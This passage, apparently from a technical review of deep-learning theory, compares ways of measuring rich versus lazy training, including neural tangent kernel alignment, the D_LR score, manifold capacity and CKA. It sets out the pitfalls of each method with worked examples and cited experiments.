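How much the kernel turns depends on the learning rate as well as the output scale and the initial weights, although gradient flow leaves the learning rate out. Baratin and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.003 left VGG19 with an effective rank about three times as high after the early drop. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues studied the effect in a setting where they could see every eigenvalue. They trained a two-layer network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 random inputs of dimension 1,000. The labels depended mainly on a single direction $\beta$ in input space, plus noise. All runs started from the same weights and used the NTK scaling.

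| Training | Learning rate | Test error | Kernel eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5.0 | 0.364 | Distribution unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | Distribution unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | Unchanged except for one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Many large eigenvalues (a heavy tail) |
| Linearised model | – | 0.319 | – |

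With a learning rate of 22, one eigenvalue separated from the rest, and its eigenvector aligned with the labels. At the same time, the top singular vector of the first-layer weights aligned with $\beta$. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training at a series of learning rates, always down to the same very low training loss, the outlier appeared only above a threshold learning rate, and the alignment became strong there too. They also proved that with small learning rates and a sufficiently wide hidden layer, the overall distribution of eigenvalues stays as it was at the start, though this doesn't rule out isolated outliers.

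This is close to the example with 2,000 inputs, in which almost the whole kernel stays random and a single direction accounts for the difference. It also supports looking at alignment instead of the shape of the spectrum. Training with Adam gave a heavy-tailed spectrum and the lowest test error, but Wang and colleagues constructed another network whose weights also had a heavy-tailed spectrum, and it predicted worse than a constant would. When the target depended on five directions, Adam did better because the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues covered those five.

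On real data the outlier is harder to see. A small convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes already had outlying eigenvalues before training, so no new one stood out afterwards. Adam and stochastic gradient descent again changed the spectrum more than full-batch gradient descent and reached higher accuracy. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets, the top eigenvector of its feature kernel became more aligned with the labels even as the corresponding eigenvalue fell.

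Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, worked out what one large step does to the kernel. They consider a two-layer network on Gaussian inputs whose labels are a function of $w^*\cdot x$ plus noise, in the limit where the width, the input dimension $d$ and the number of examples grow together. After a single large step on the first layer, the feature kernel is approximately

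$$k_1(x,x')=k_0(\Gamma^{1/2}x,\,\Gamma^{1/2}x'),\qquad \Gamma=A\,I+B\,w^*w^{*\top},$$

where $k_0$ is the initial feature kernel and $A$ is close to 1 unless the step is of order $d$. The network behaves as if someone had stretched the inputs along $w^*$ and then applied the old kernel. The number $B$ grows with the square of the step size, so larger steps stretch more.

For ReLU units, Lobo and colleagues calculated how the leading eigenfunctions change. The eigenvalue of the linear function $w^*\cdot x$ becomes about $1+B/A$ times that of linear functions of perpendicular directions, which the stretch does not increase. The top eigenfunction, which at first depends only on the length of the input, gains a component that is quadratic in $w^*\cdot x$. Further down the spectrum, the eigenvalues decay at the same rate as before.

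The quadratic component appears whether or not the labels contain a quadratic part. So after one step the kernel has turned towards the input direction that the labels depend on, rather than exactly towards the labels. The cosine with $yy^\top$ measures only the part of this change that overlaps with the current labels, so it could understate how useful the new kernel would be for other functions of the same direction.

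## The view that richness is better measured without the tangent kernel

Some researchers prefer to measure richness without the NTK, partly because it takes so much computation. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) leave it out of their analysis because they consider it infeasible to compute even for moderately large vision models.

Proponents of this view also object to what researchers compare the kernel with. Kernel distance requires the initial kernel, and label alignment requires the labels, which means label alignment partly measures how well the network does its task. Testing whether rich training improves performance requires a measure of richness that doesn't also measure performance.

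Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that the word "rich" is too broad. Two networks can both move far from their initial kernels yet organise their features quite differently, and a single number will not reveal the difference. They also want a method that works on brains, where neuroscientists can record the activity of neurons but can't precisely track the strengths of the connections, the parameters needed to compute an NTK.

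### Counting the directions that features use

The measure that Nam and colleagues propose relies on rich training's tendency to reduce the number of directions along which the features vary. In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, small initial weights led to a first layer close to $a\beta^\top$, so the activations of the hidden units all varied along one direction, however many units there were. A single output needs only one direction, and with $C$ outputs, rich training tends to leave about $C$ significant directions. Lazy training keeps the features close to their random initial values, which are spread over many more directions.

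To measure this, Nam and colleagues compare the activations just before the last layer with the outputs just after it:

1. Run $n$ inputs through the network. Record the $p$ activations of the last hidden layer and the $C$ outputs for each.
2. Compute the feature kernel $K_\varphi$ from the activations.
3. Build the kernel of an ideally economical network, whose features span only the learned outputs:

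$$K_{\text{MP}}=a_1\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top+a_2P .$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the space that the $C$ outputs span, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are any positive numbers.

4. Report

$$D_{LR}=1-\text{CKA}(K_\varphi,K_{\text{MP}}).$$

A score of 0 is the richest possible and 1 the laziest. The values of $a_1$ and $a_2$ don't matter, because centring removes the constant term and CKA ignores overall size. (This assumes that some combination of the outputs is constant, which was the case throughout training in their experiments.)

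The score is easiest to interpret when all the feature directions are equally large. The outputs of a perfect ten-class classifier span nine directions after centring. If the features have $k$ equally large directions, including these nine, the score is $1-\sqrt{9/k}$. It is 0 for $k=9$, 0.5 for $k=36$ and 0.9 for $k=900$.

The calculation uses neither the initial kernel nor the labels. The projection comes from the network's own outputs, so a network that is confidently wrong can still score 0. The calculation needs $n$ forward passes and then about $npC$ operations, and $n$ only needs to be slightly larger than $p$. It took less than a minute on a laptop for each reported experiment.

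### Neural collapse

For classifiers, a score of 0 corresponds to a known end state of training called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It can appear when training continues after the network has fitted every training example, and it has four parts:

- The last-layer activations of all training examples in a class converge to the same point, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, once one subtracts their overall mean. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle.
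- The readout weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision amounts to choosing the nearest class mean.

Nam and colleagues proved that the first two parts follow if the classes are equal in size, the network classifies every example perfectly with outputs of exactly 0 and 1, and its feature kernel has the ideal form. One can see this from distances. In that case $K_{\text{MP}}$ has one value, $u$, for any two examples of the same class and a smaller value, $v$, for any two of different classes. The squared distance between two feature vectors is

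$$K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x'),$$

which is $2u-2u=0$ within a class and $2(u-v)$ between any two classes. So each class is a single point, and all the points are equally far apart.

The usual measure of collapse divides the variation within classes by the variation between them. It needs labels, has no upper limit and can be numerically unstable. $D_{LR}$ avoids these problems and also applies to regression. When Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to output an MNIST digit's value as a single number, its features had just two significant directions, one of which was constant across images.

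### Comparing architectures and training methods

The table gives some of their main comparisons. The last column is the number of equally large directions that would produce the same score, calculated from the formula above with $C-1$ in place of 9. Real features are not equally large, so this number is only a rough guide.

| Network and data | Condition | Test accuracy | $D_{LR}$ | Equivalent directions |
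|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Only the last layer trained | 96.8% | 0.51 | 37 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | All layers trained | 99.1% | 0.043 | 10 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Without batch normalisation | 21.7% | 0.66 | 860 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | With batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.073 | 115 |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | – | 55.4% | 0.48 | 33 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | – | 94.8% | 0.026 | 9 |

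All six networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training data. The MNIST comparison is the best test of the measure because the right answer is known. A network that trains only its last layer is exactly linear in the weights it trains, so it is lazy by construction. The MNIST scores differ by a factor of 12, although the test accuracies differ by only 2.3 percentage points.

Nam and colleagues reported a new result for VGG-16, concluding that batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance over each batch, moved the network from lazy to rich training. With batch normalisation, only about 100 directions in the last hidden layer were significant, one for each class. Without it, the eigenvalues decayed slowly and the readout used many more of the 4,096 available directions. Several successive convolutional layers also had almost the same feature statistics, which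 suggests that mainly the last few layers had learned anything. This is good evidence that the features differed greatly, but it doesn't establish that the worse-performing network followed its linearised model, since nobody measured its NTK or trained the linearised model for comparison.

The score can also rise during training. The fully connected network on CIFAR-10 at first used mainly ten directions, but started to use more around epoch 30. Nam and colleagues speculate that its earlier layers could not learn good enough features, so the last layer had to compensate.

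High test accuracy often went with a low $D_{LR}$. Of three learning rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the one with the best test accuracy also had the lowest $D_{LR}$. But randomly shuffling all the CIFAR-10 training labels gave a $D_{LR}$ of 0.034, compared with 0.031 for correct labels, while test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 9.5%. On MNIST images with the labels written into them, the rich network generalised much worse than the lazy one. The paper also reports that $D_{LR}$ gave the expected answer in tests with rescaled targets and strong weight decay, where other measures did not.

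To help explain a richness score, Nam and colleagues plot three properties of each eigenfunction of the feature kernel: its size, how much the readout uses it, and how well it matches the target. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the larger eigenfunctions matched the target better during training, and their match improved faster. Under silent alignment, an eigenfunction's match should improve before its size grows, but that theory assumes whitened inputs.

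### How classes occupy feature space

Chou and colleagues measure how easily a linear classifier could separate whole classes. They define a class's manifold as the last-layer activations of all its test images, together with every point between them. To measure how separable $P$ such manifolds are, one can randomly assign each class to one of two groups, project the activations onto a random subspace, and check whether a flat boundary separates the groups. The critical dimension is the smallest subspace dimension in which the groups are separable at least half the time. The manifold capacity is $P$ divided by the critical dimension.

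If each class is a single random point, the capacity is 2, so 100 classes need about 50 dimensions. Classes that spread out need more. Two properties account for much of this. The radius $R$ is the size of the spread within a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. The dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the class spreads. When the classes are not strongly correlated,

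$$\text{capacity}\approx\frac{1+R^{-2}}{D}.$$

A network can therefore reach a higher capacity in different ways:

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Dimensions needed for 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 250 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.36 | 277 |

The classes are wider in the last row than in the first, but they are easier to separate because they vary in so few directions.

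Chou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random point clouds, and VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while varying the output scale. Capacity rose more in the richer runs. They also proved that capacity increases with the learning rate after one gradient step on the first layer of a very wide network with a fixed readout. In this setting, test accuracy increases with capacity.

In the two-layer networks, capacity separated the output scales better than weight changes or the label alignment of either the NTK or the feature kernel. This comparison leaves out kernel distance (how far the kernel moves), which tracks the output scale most directly. It is therefore evidence against measuring richness by label alignment, but not against measuring it by kernel distance.

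The geometry is more useful for separating kinds of rich training. As Chou and colleagues made the two-layer networks richer, the radius and dimension of the classes both fell at first. In still richer runs, the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling, as in the last row of the table. In VGG-11, they identified four stages: the classes contracted, became more correlated with one another, moved apart, and then stabilised. Much of this happened after accuracy had levelled off.

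Capacity also helps to distinguish what a network learned from what it started with. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 300 units on standard neuroscience tasks, using initial weight matrices of different rank. Earlier work had found that low-rank starts lead to larger weight changes, and hence to richer training. Capacity also increased more from these starts, but only because it began lower, and all the networks ended with about the same capacity. Networks with low-rank starts reached it with a larger radius and smaller dimension than those with high-rank starts.

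Very rich training can produce features that transfer poorly to a new task. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted a new linear classifier on their features to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The classifier's accuracy improved with richness at first, then dropped sharply in what they call the ultra-rich regime, with no such drop on CIFAR-10. In VGG-11, the features within each CIFAR-100 class had spread out more, while in ResNet-18 they varied in more directions. Neural collapse could plausibly explain the drop, since features that keep only about ten directions leave little room to separate 100 new classes.

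### Rich and lazy networks that look alike

Both $D_{LR}$ and most kernel comparisons rely on CKA or a similar cosine measure. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, found that such scores can miss the difference between rich and lazy networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer to classify points from a two-dimensional square, using small initial weights for rich training and large ones for lazy training. They then compared the hidden activations of the two kinds of network.

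Rich and lazy networks looked almost identical under Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. In a broader comparison that also varied the task and the random initialization, CKA and other standard similarity scores showed only minimal differences between the regimes. Some scores were high for the networks that had the least in common.

Their own method, metric similarity analysis, compares how two networks stretch the input space. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the hidden activations with respect to the input coordinates, the matrix $G=J^\top J$ gives the length in feature space of any small step in the input. (The NTK also multiplies derivatives, but with respect to the parameters.) For two networks with matrices $G$ and $G'$ at the same input, one solves $Gv=\lambda G'v$ and computes

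$$d=1-\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}},$$

then averages over inputs. If one network stretches everything by the same factor relative to the other, $d$ is 0. If it doubles lengths in one direction and leaves the other unchanged, $\lambda$ is 4 and 1, so $d=0.5$.

By this measure, rich and lazy networks differed from each other much more than networks trained in the same regime from different random starts. The rich networks drew inputs towards the centres of their classes and stretched the space near class boundaries, while the lazy ones stayed close to their random initial geometry. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes a similar contrast in networks that learned the logical function XOR. The lazy networks had mostly flat representations with random curvature, and only the rich ones generalised to a region of inputs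 held out from training.

These results are a problem for CKA on hidden activations, but less clearly for the NTK. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared the hidden activations of rich networks with those of lazy ones, whereas the kernel distance compares a network's NTK with its initial NTK, and $D_{LR}$ compares a network's features with its outputs. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's method is also limited in practice because it requires the network's function as well as its activations, and a low-dimensional description of the inputs. For images, this means choosing a low-dimensional slice, for instance by interpolating between a few examples.

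### Replies from those who use the NTK

The objection that the NTK takes too much computation is partly out of date. Nam and colleagues write that NTK methods scale with the square of the number of parameters, but for a fixed set of probe inputs, the computation needed for the kernel matrix grows only linearly with that number. The gentk library of Hazelden and colleagues can estimate alignment, effective rank and the leading eigenvectors. *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant* (2025) reports NTK estimates on a single GPU for ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, with up to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. $D_{LR}$ still takes far less computation. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and ten classes, it takes about $10^7$ operations after the forward passes, while computing the full NTK directly for a network with ten million parameters takes about $10^{15}$.

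A more serious limit is that $D_{LR}$ is computed only from the last hidden layer, whereas the full NTK includes every layer's contribution. Nam and colleagues tried earlier layers and found little extra information about richness, but they point out that the score is hard to interpret there because those features pass through further nonlinearities before they reach the output.

$D_{LR}$ also assumes that the outputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, as in classification with equally common classes. Suppose instead that a network has two uncorrelated outputs, one four times as strong as the other. The difference in strength can come from the features or from the readout weights:

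| Relative size of the two features | Relative size of the readout weights | $D_{LR}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 0 |
| 2 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.25 |

All three networks compute the same function from features that span only the outputs, yet their scores differ. Weight decay can shift a network from one row to another. Language models also usually have many more outputs than units in the last hidden layer. The outputs can then span every direction the features have, so the score cannot show whether the network uses only a few of them.

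The deepest disagreement is about how $D_{LR}$ relates to laziness. A fixed NTK guarantees that the outputs follow the linearised model, but a low-rank feature kernel does not. In a linear network with several hidden units and the upstream start described earlier, training changes the first-layer weights by much more than their tiny initial values, so all the units end up responding to the target direction. $D_{LR}$ is then close to 0, which indicates very rich training, even though the NTK hardly changes and the run is lazy by that measure.

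$D_{LR}$ describes the features a network has without comparing them to a reference point, so it can't show by itself when the network acquired them. For example, if one copies a network from the end of a rich run and trains the copy with a learning rate near zero, $D_{LR}$ stays low even though almost nothing changes during the new training.

*Two Speeds of Learning*, a later paper by Chou and colleagues, combines the two kinds of measure. It uses the critical dimension to track the quality of the features, and the label alignment of the feature kernel to track the direction in which the readout learns. It also fits a new linear classifier to the features at each stage. If this classifier does much better than the network, the features are good enough and the problem is in the readout, which neither the NTK nor the geometry would show alone.

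## When do kernel comparisons give a false reading?

A kernel comparison makes a rich run look lazy if the measure ignores the kind of change that took place, or if the change came before the first measurement. It can also make a run look rich when the network has learned nothing. Most of these errors can be explained mathematically and are fairly easy to check for.

### Growth that the cosine ignores

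Take the smallest network with two layers, $f(x)=abx$, where $a$, $b$ and $x$ are single numbers. Its kernel is

$$K(x,x')=(a^2+b^2)\,xx'.$$

If both weights grow from 0.1 to 1, the factor in front grows from 0.02 to 2. The kernel becomes 100 times as large, but its alignment with the initial kernel stays at exactly 1.

The linearised model predicts this run poorly. Suppose there is one training input, $x=1$, with target 1. The output $c=ab$ then follows $dc/dt=2c(1-c)$ and rises from 0.01 to 0.5 by $t=2.3$. The linearised model, whose kernel stays at 0.02, doesn't reach 0.5 until $t=34$. The run is therefore rich by definition, but the cosine does not reflect this.

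Something similar happens in practice. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) tracked the NTK of image classifiers during ordinary training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The kernel's norm rose rapidly, mostly through scaling, while its correlation with the initial kernel changed much less.

An earlier section gave a reason to disregard growth: in kernel regression, a constant factor cancels out of the final function. With weight decay it no longer cancels. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^D$. (A ReLU network with $D$ layers and no biases is one.) If the kernel stayed fixed, weight decay of strength $\mu$ would leave a fraction

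$$\frac{D\mu}{\lambda_j+D\mu}$$

of the target unfitted along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. With $D\mu=1$, eigenvalues of 10 and 1 leave 9% and 50% unfitted. A kernel ten times as large leaves 1% and 9%, so growth changes what the network learns as well as how fast. Early stopping has a similar effect, because a larger kernel fits more of the slow patterns in the same time.

The remedy is to report the growth factor $g=\lVert K_t\rVert_F/\lVert K_0\rVert_F$ next to the kernel distance.

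### Change without learning

Kernel comparisons can also suggest rich training when a network has learned almost nothing. Nam and colleagues built an extreme case by training a fully connected network on MNIST with a negligible learning rate, so that weight decay dominated. After 200 epochs, accuracy was still about 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. But the CKA similarity between the current and initial feature kernels (not the full NTKs) had fallen from 1.0 to 0.20, which one would normally read as very rich training.

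The obvious explanation is that the weights shrank, but shrinking alone isn't enough. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies both the feature kernel and the NTK by $c^{2(D-1)}$, and the cosine stays at 1. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*, derived a similar result for infinitely wide homogeneous networks that are also fitting data. Weight decay makes their NTK shrink as $e^{-2(D-1)\mu t}$ and never turns it. (The derivation relies on a conjecture about wide networks, which others had proved for polynomial nonlinearities and checked numerically for common ones.)

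Nam and colleagues don't explain the fall to 0.20, and their reported settings make it harder to explain. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and weight decay of $10^{-3}$, ordinary stochastic gradient descent shrinks the weights by one part in a billion per step, so even a million steps would shrink them by only 0.1%. The reported squared norm fell from 3,100 to 0.000022, which means the weights shrank by a factor of about 12,000. The decay must have been much stronger than those settings imply.

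The squared norm varied by about 11% between runs at the start but by only 0.01% at the end. A common shrinking factor would have preserved the 11%, so the change does not look like uniform shrinking either. What remained of the weights had apparently settled at values that did not depend on the random start.

Biases are a plausible culprit. Pracher and colleagues list them, along with normalisation layers, some residual connections and standard attention, among the components that generally break homogeneity. A small example shows how much difference they can make. Let two second-layer units compute

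$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(4x_1-1),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2+1),$$

where a first layer with weights of 1 passes on the inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Now multiply every weight and bias by $\tfrac14$. The inputs pass through two layers of weights, but the biases enter only once, so the units become

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac14x_1-\tfrac14\big),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac1{16}x_2+\tfrac14\big).$$

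The first unit is now off for every input. It used to supply most of the variation, so CKA with the initial feature kernel, computed over the four possible inputs, drops from 1 to 0.11 without any learning.

In the weight-decay run, the $D_{LR}$ score rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating that no rich learning took place. The exact value is not very meaningful, because a network with such tiny weights has almost no learned function for its features to span.

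Weight decay also distorts the relative change $R$. When a kernel shrinks towards zero without changing direction, $R$ approaches 1. For a three-layer homogeneous network in the infinite-width limit, $R$ is 0.98 at $\mu t=1$. In long runs, the initial kernel is no longer a useful reference even for rich networks. According to *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022), a lazy network's kernel decays to zero under weight decay, while a rich network's kernel settles at a nonzero value to which the initial weights contribute exponentially little.

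One can check for all this by applying the same weight decay to a copy of the network that receives no gradient from the data. Only movement beyond the copy's counts as evidence of learning.

### A wrong order among rich runs

In a second test, Nam and colleagues divided the training targets by $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ should make training lazier, so similarity to the initial kernel should increase from the top of the table below to the bottom. They again used the feature kernel, and the ranges are one standard deviation.

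| $\alpha$ | Test accuracy | Similarity to the initial kernel | $D_{LR}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92.7% | 0.068 ± 0.002 | 0.049 ± 0.004 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 0.041 ± 0.005 | 0.11 ± 0.01 |
| 20 | 88.3% | 0.052 ± 0.018 | 0.56 ± 0.06 |

$D_{LR}$ puts the runs in the expected order, but the similarity does not. The spread in the last row covers both of the other similarities, so only the first two rows are clearly reversed.

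All three similarities are also close to zero. A lazy run should stay near 1, so by this measure none of the runs was close to lazy, and all the kernels had lost nearly all resemblance to where they started. The cosine does little to distinguish kernels that have changed this much. In the earlier two-input example, it was barely different for starting scales of 0.1 and 0.01, although the kernel grew a hundred times more in the second case.

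The optimiser may have contributed. For the figure that visualises this test, Nam and colleagues trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Under plain gradient descent, if the outputs start near zero, small targets produce small gradients and the weights barely move. Adam largely cancels that effect, so a network with tiny targets can still change its features substantially.

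These results are evidence against ranking rich runs by the feature kernel's cosine, but we can infer much less from them about the full NTK. Geiger and colleagues found that the relative change of the full NTK closely followed the output scale over many orders of magnitude.

### Too few inputs for the number of features

With only two probe inputs, as in the earlier worked example, CKA is always 1. A milder form of this problem persists with thousands of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of two sets of completely random, unrelated features. With $n$ inputs and $p$ features in each set, it simplifies to

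$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

For 1,000 inputs, the alignment between two kernels built from independent random features is about 0.09 with 100 features, 0.50 with 1,000 and 0.99 with 100,000. The inflation comes from the diagonal of the kernel matrix. With many random features, each input is much more similar to itself than to any other input, so both kernels are close to the identity matrix and therefore to each other.

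The NTK is especially prone to this inflation because its features are the components of the gradient, one per parameter. For a network with ten million parameters and 1,000 probe inputs, the formula gives 0.9999. Real gradients vary along far fewer directions than random vectors would, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it can't be calculated from the parameter count.

Murphy and colleagues also compared brain recordings with the layers of two image classifiers. Shuffling which recording belonged to which picture hardly lowered the ordinary CKA, and made no difference for one of the two recording methods. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to a representation, or shuffling its kernel, raised the ordinary CKA.

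The usual correction drops the diagonals. Let $\tilde K$ be the uncentred kernel matrix with zeros on its diagonal. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the corrected inner product of two kernels as

$$\hat H(K,K')=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde K')-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde K'\mathbf 1}{n-2}+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K'\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

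Debiased CKA is $\hat H(K,K')$ divided by the square root of $\hat H(K,K)\,\hat H(K',K')$. It needs more than three inputs and can be negative. On Murphy and colleagues' random and shuffled data, it was about zero, as it should be.

Debiasing isn't always the right choice for an NTK, however. Suppose the kernel is $I+\varepsilon\,yy^\top/n$, with balanced labels of ±1. Off the diagonal, it is a multiple of $yy^\top$, so its debiased alignment with the labels is exactly 1 for any positive $\varepsilon$. Yet with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the network learns the labels only 1% faster than any other pattern. The diagonal interferes with estimates of how a kernel relates *different* inputs, but it also affects how the network's outputs on the training set change during training. The ordinary cosine is therefore better for questions about training speed, and the debiased one for questions about structure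 that carries over to new inputs.

A further error arises when someone measures only some of a network's units. Chun and colleagues found that the debiased score is then too low, by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{q}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma'-1}{q'}\Big)}},$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the numbers of sampled units and $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ the effective numbers of directions in the two representations. If two perfectly aligned representations each have 300 directions and one samples 200 units from each independently, the score is about 0.40 instead of 1. They offer an estimator that corrects for this too, but it needs the activations themselves and not just the kernels. Using all the units avoids the problem, and in an artificial network that is usually possible.

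### One input that outweighs the rest

The cosine squares the entries of each kernel, so large entries dominate it. In an NTK, an input whose gradient is ten times as long as the others' has a diagonal entry 100 times as large. If one diagonal entry of an identity kernel on 100 inputs rises to 100, the cosine between the old and new kernels is 0.20, even though the entries for the other 99 inputs are unchanged. An outlier present in both kernels can instead hide a change in the other inputs. Suppose the kernel on the other 99 inputs starts as the identity and ends with every entry equal to 1. The cosine for those 99 alone is 0.10, but including the outlier raises it to 0.71.

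Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for centred feature kernels. Copy a set of feature vectors and move some of them a distance $c$ in one direction, leaving a subset $S$ where it was. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert\text{mean of }S\rVert^2}{\text{mean squared length}}\;\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}},$$

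where $\rho$ is the share of points in $S$, the overall mean is zero, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective number of dimensions. The same limit covers a single outlier, for which the first factor is roughly one over the number of inputs.

One test used features from the last hidden layer of a convolutional network, computed on 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Moving the features of some images in a direction that left the class boundaries intact lowered centered kernel alignment (CKA) with the original features to nearly zero. A single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one image's features had the same effect on CKA, but required a much larger distance.

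High scores can also mislead. The early layers of a trained network had high CKA with those of an untrained one, even though their filters looked completely different. High CKA with an untrained network is therefore weak evidence that an early layer has learned nothing.

Davari and colleagues then fine-tuned a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers, including the outline of a Christmas tree, while keeping its accuracy within a percentage point of the original 85.9%. Ordinary training doesn't optimise for CKA, so this shows that such patterns can occur without a large change in accuracy, but not how often they do. The researchers recommend using several similarity measures together. For an NTK, it also helps to divide each entry by the lengths of the two gradients, which sets the diagonal to 1, and check whether the result still holds.

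### Labels that fit the kernel from the start

Alignment with the labels cannot exceed 1, so it has little room to rise if it starts near 1. In the network $f(x)=abx$ with labels proportional to $x$, label alignment is already 1 before training, and it stays there whether training is lazy or rich.

Equal rises from different starting points are not comparable either. Suppose that 100 inputs have a kernel with one eigenvalue along the labels and 99 others equal to 1:

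| Label alignment, start and end | Eigenvalue along the labels, start and end | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.19 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 1.9-fold |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 20.5 to 70 | 3.4-fold |

Unbalanced classes alone can make the alignment start high. If 90% of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1, a kernel with the same value in every entry has an uncentred label alignment of 0.64, although it does not distinguish between any two inputs. Centring removes this error. When a high start has other causes, researchers should report the starting value along with the rise, and treat a flat curve that starts high as uninformative.

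### A reference point that comes too late

The kernels that Fort and colleagues tracked changed fastest in the first few epochs. A comparison that starts from the first saved checkpoint, often one or more epochs into training, misses that change and can make a rich run look nearly lazy. The loss curve can't be used to choose the starting point, because under silent alignment the kernel changes direction before the loss falls. In a wide residual network that Atanasov and colleagues trained, label alignment was close to its final value by the time the kernel had reached a tenth of its final norm.

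How sharply the early phase appears to end depends partly on the plot's axes. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) measured how well the empirical NTK from different points in training performs as a fixed kernel. On logarithmic axes, performance improved at about the same rate through most of training, with no visible break after the first epochs. A power law also shows no break on logarithmic axes, but it can look like a burst followed by a plateau on an ordinary time axis. For example, an error that falls as $1/\sqrt t$ halves between epochs 1 and 4 but takes until epoch 100 to reach a tenth. The 2022 result is a reason to doubt that late kernel movement is unimportant, though it does not contradict Fort and colleagues, who measured the kernel's movement and not its performance.

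Saving the weights at step 0 and then at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on takes little storage and covers both phases.

### Adam and cross-entropy

The link between a fixed NTK and lazy predictions assumes plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam give each parameter $w_j$ its own step size $\eta_j$. Ignoring momentum, the kernel that drives the outputs is then

$$K_\eta(x,x')=\sum_j\eta_j\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_j},$$

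and the $\eta_j$ change during training. Atanasov and colleagues point out that this kernel is the relevant one for their Adam runs, but they report the plain NTK because their software could not compute the other.

Early in training, Adam behaves approximately like sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) derives the matching kernel, which replaces one input's gradient with its signs. This kernel can differ greatly from the plain one. Suppose two inputs have gradients that are both 1 on one parameter, but 0.1 and −0.1 on each of 100 others. The plain kernel is $1-100\times0.01=0$, so a step on one input should not affect the other. The sign kernel is $1-100\times0.1=-9$, so the step should push the other input's output strongly in the opposite direction.

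Even this kernel is limited when a batch has several examples, because the sign of a sum of gradients is not the sum of their signs. The effect of the batch is then no longer the sum of the effects of its examples. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) notes that ordinary gradient descent with large batches is equivalent to taking many tiny steps on one example at a time, but sign descent is not.

A plain NTK is still informative under Adam, since a large change in its direction means that the gradients have changed. But a constant NTK proves less under Adam than under gradient descent, because two networks with identical NTKs can learn differently. For example, rotating the parameter space preserves every inner product of gradients but changes Adam's path.

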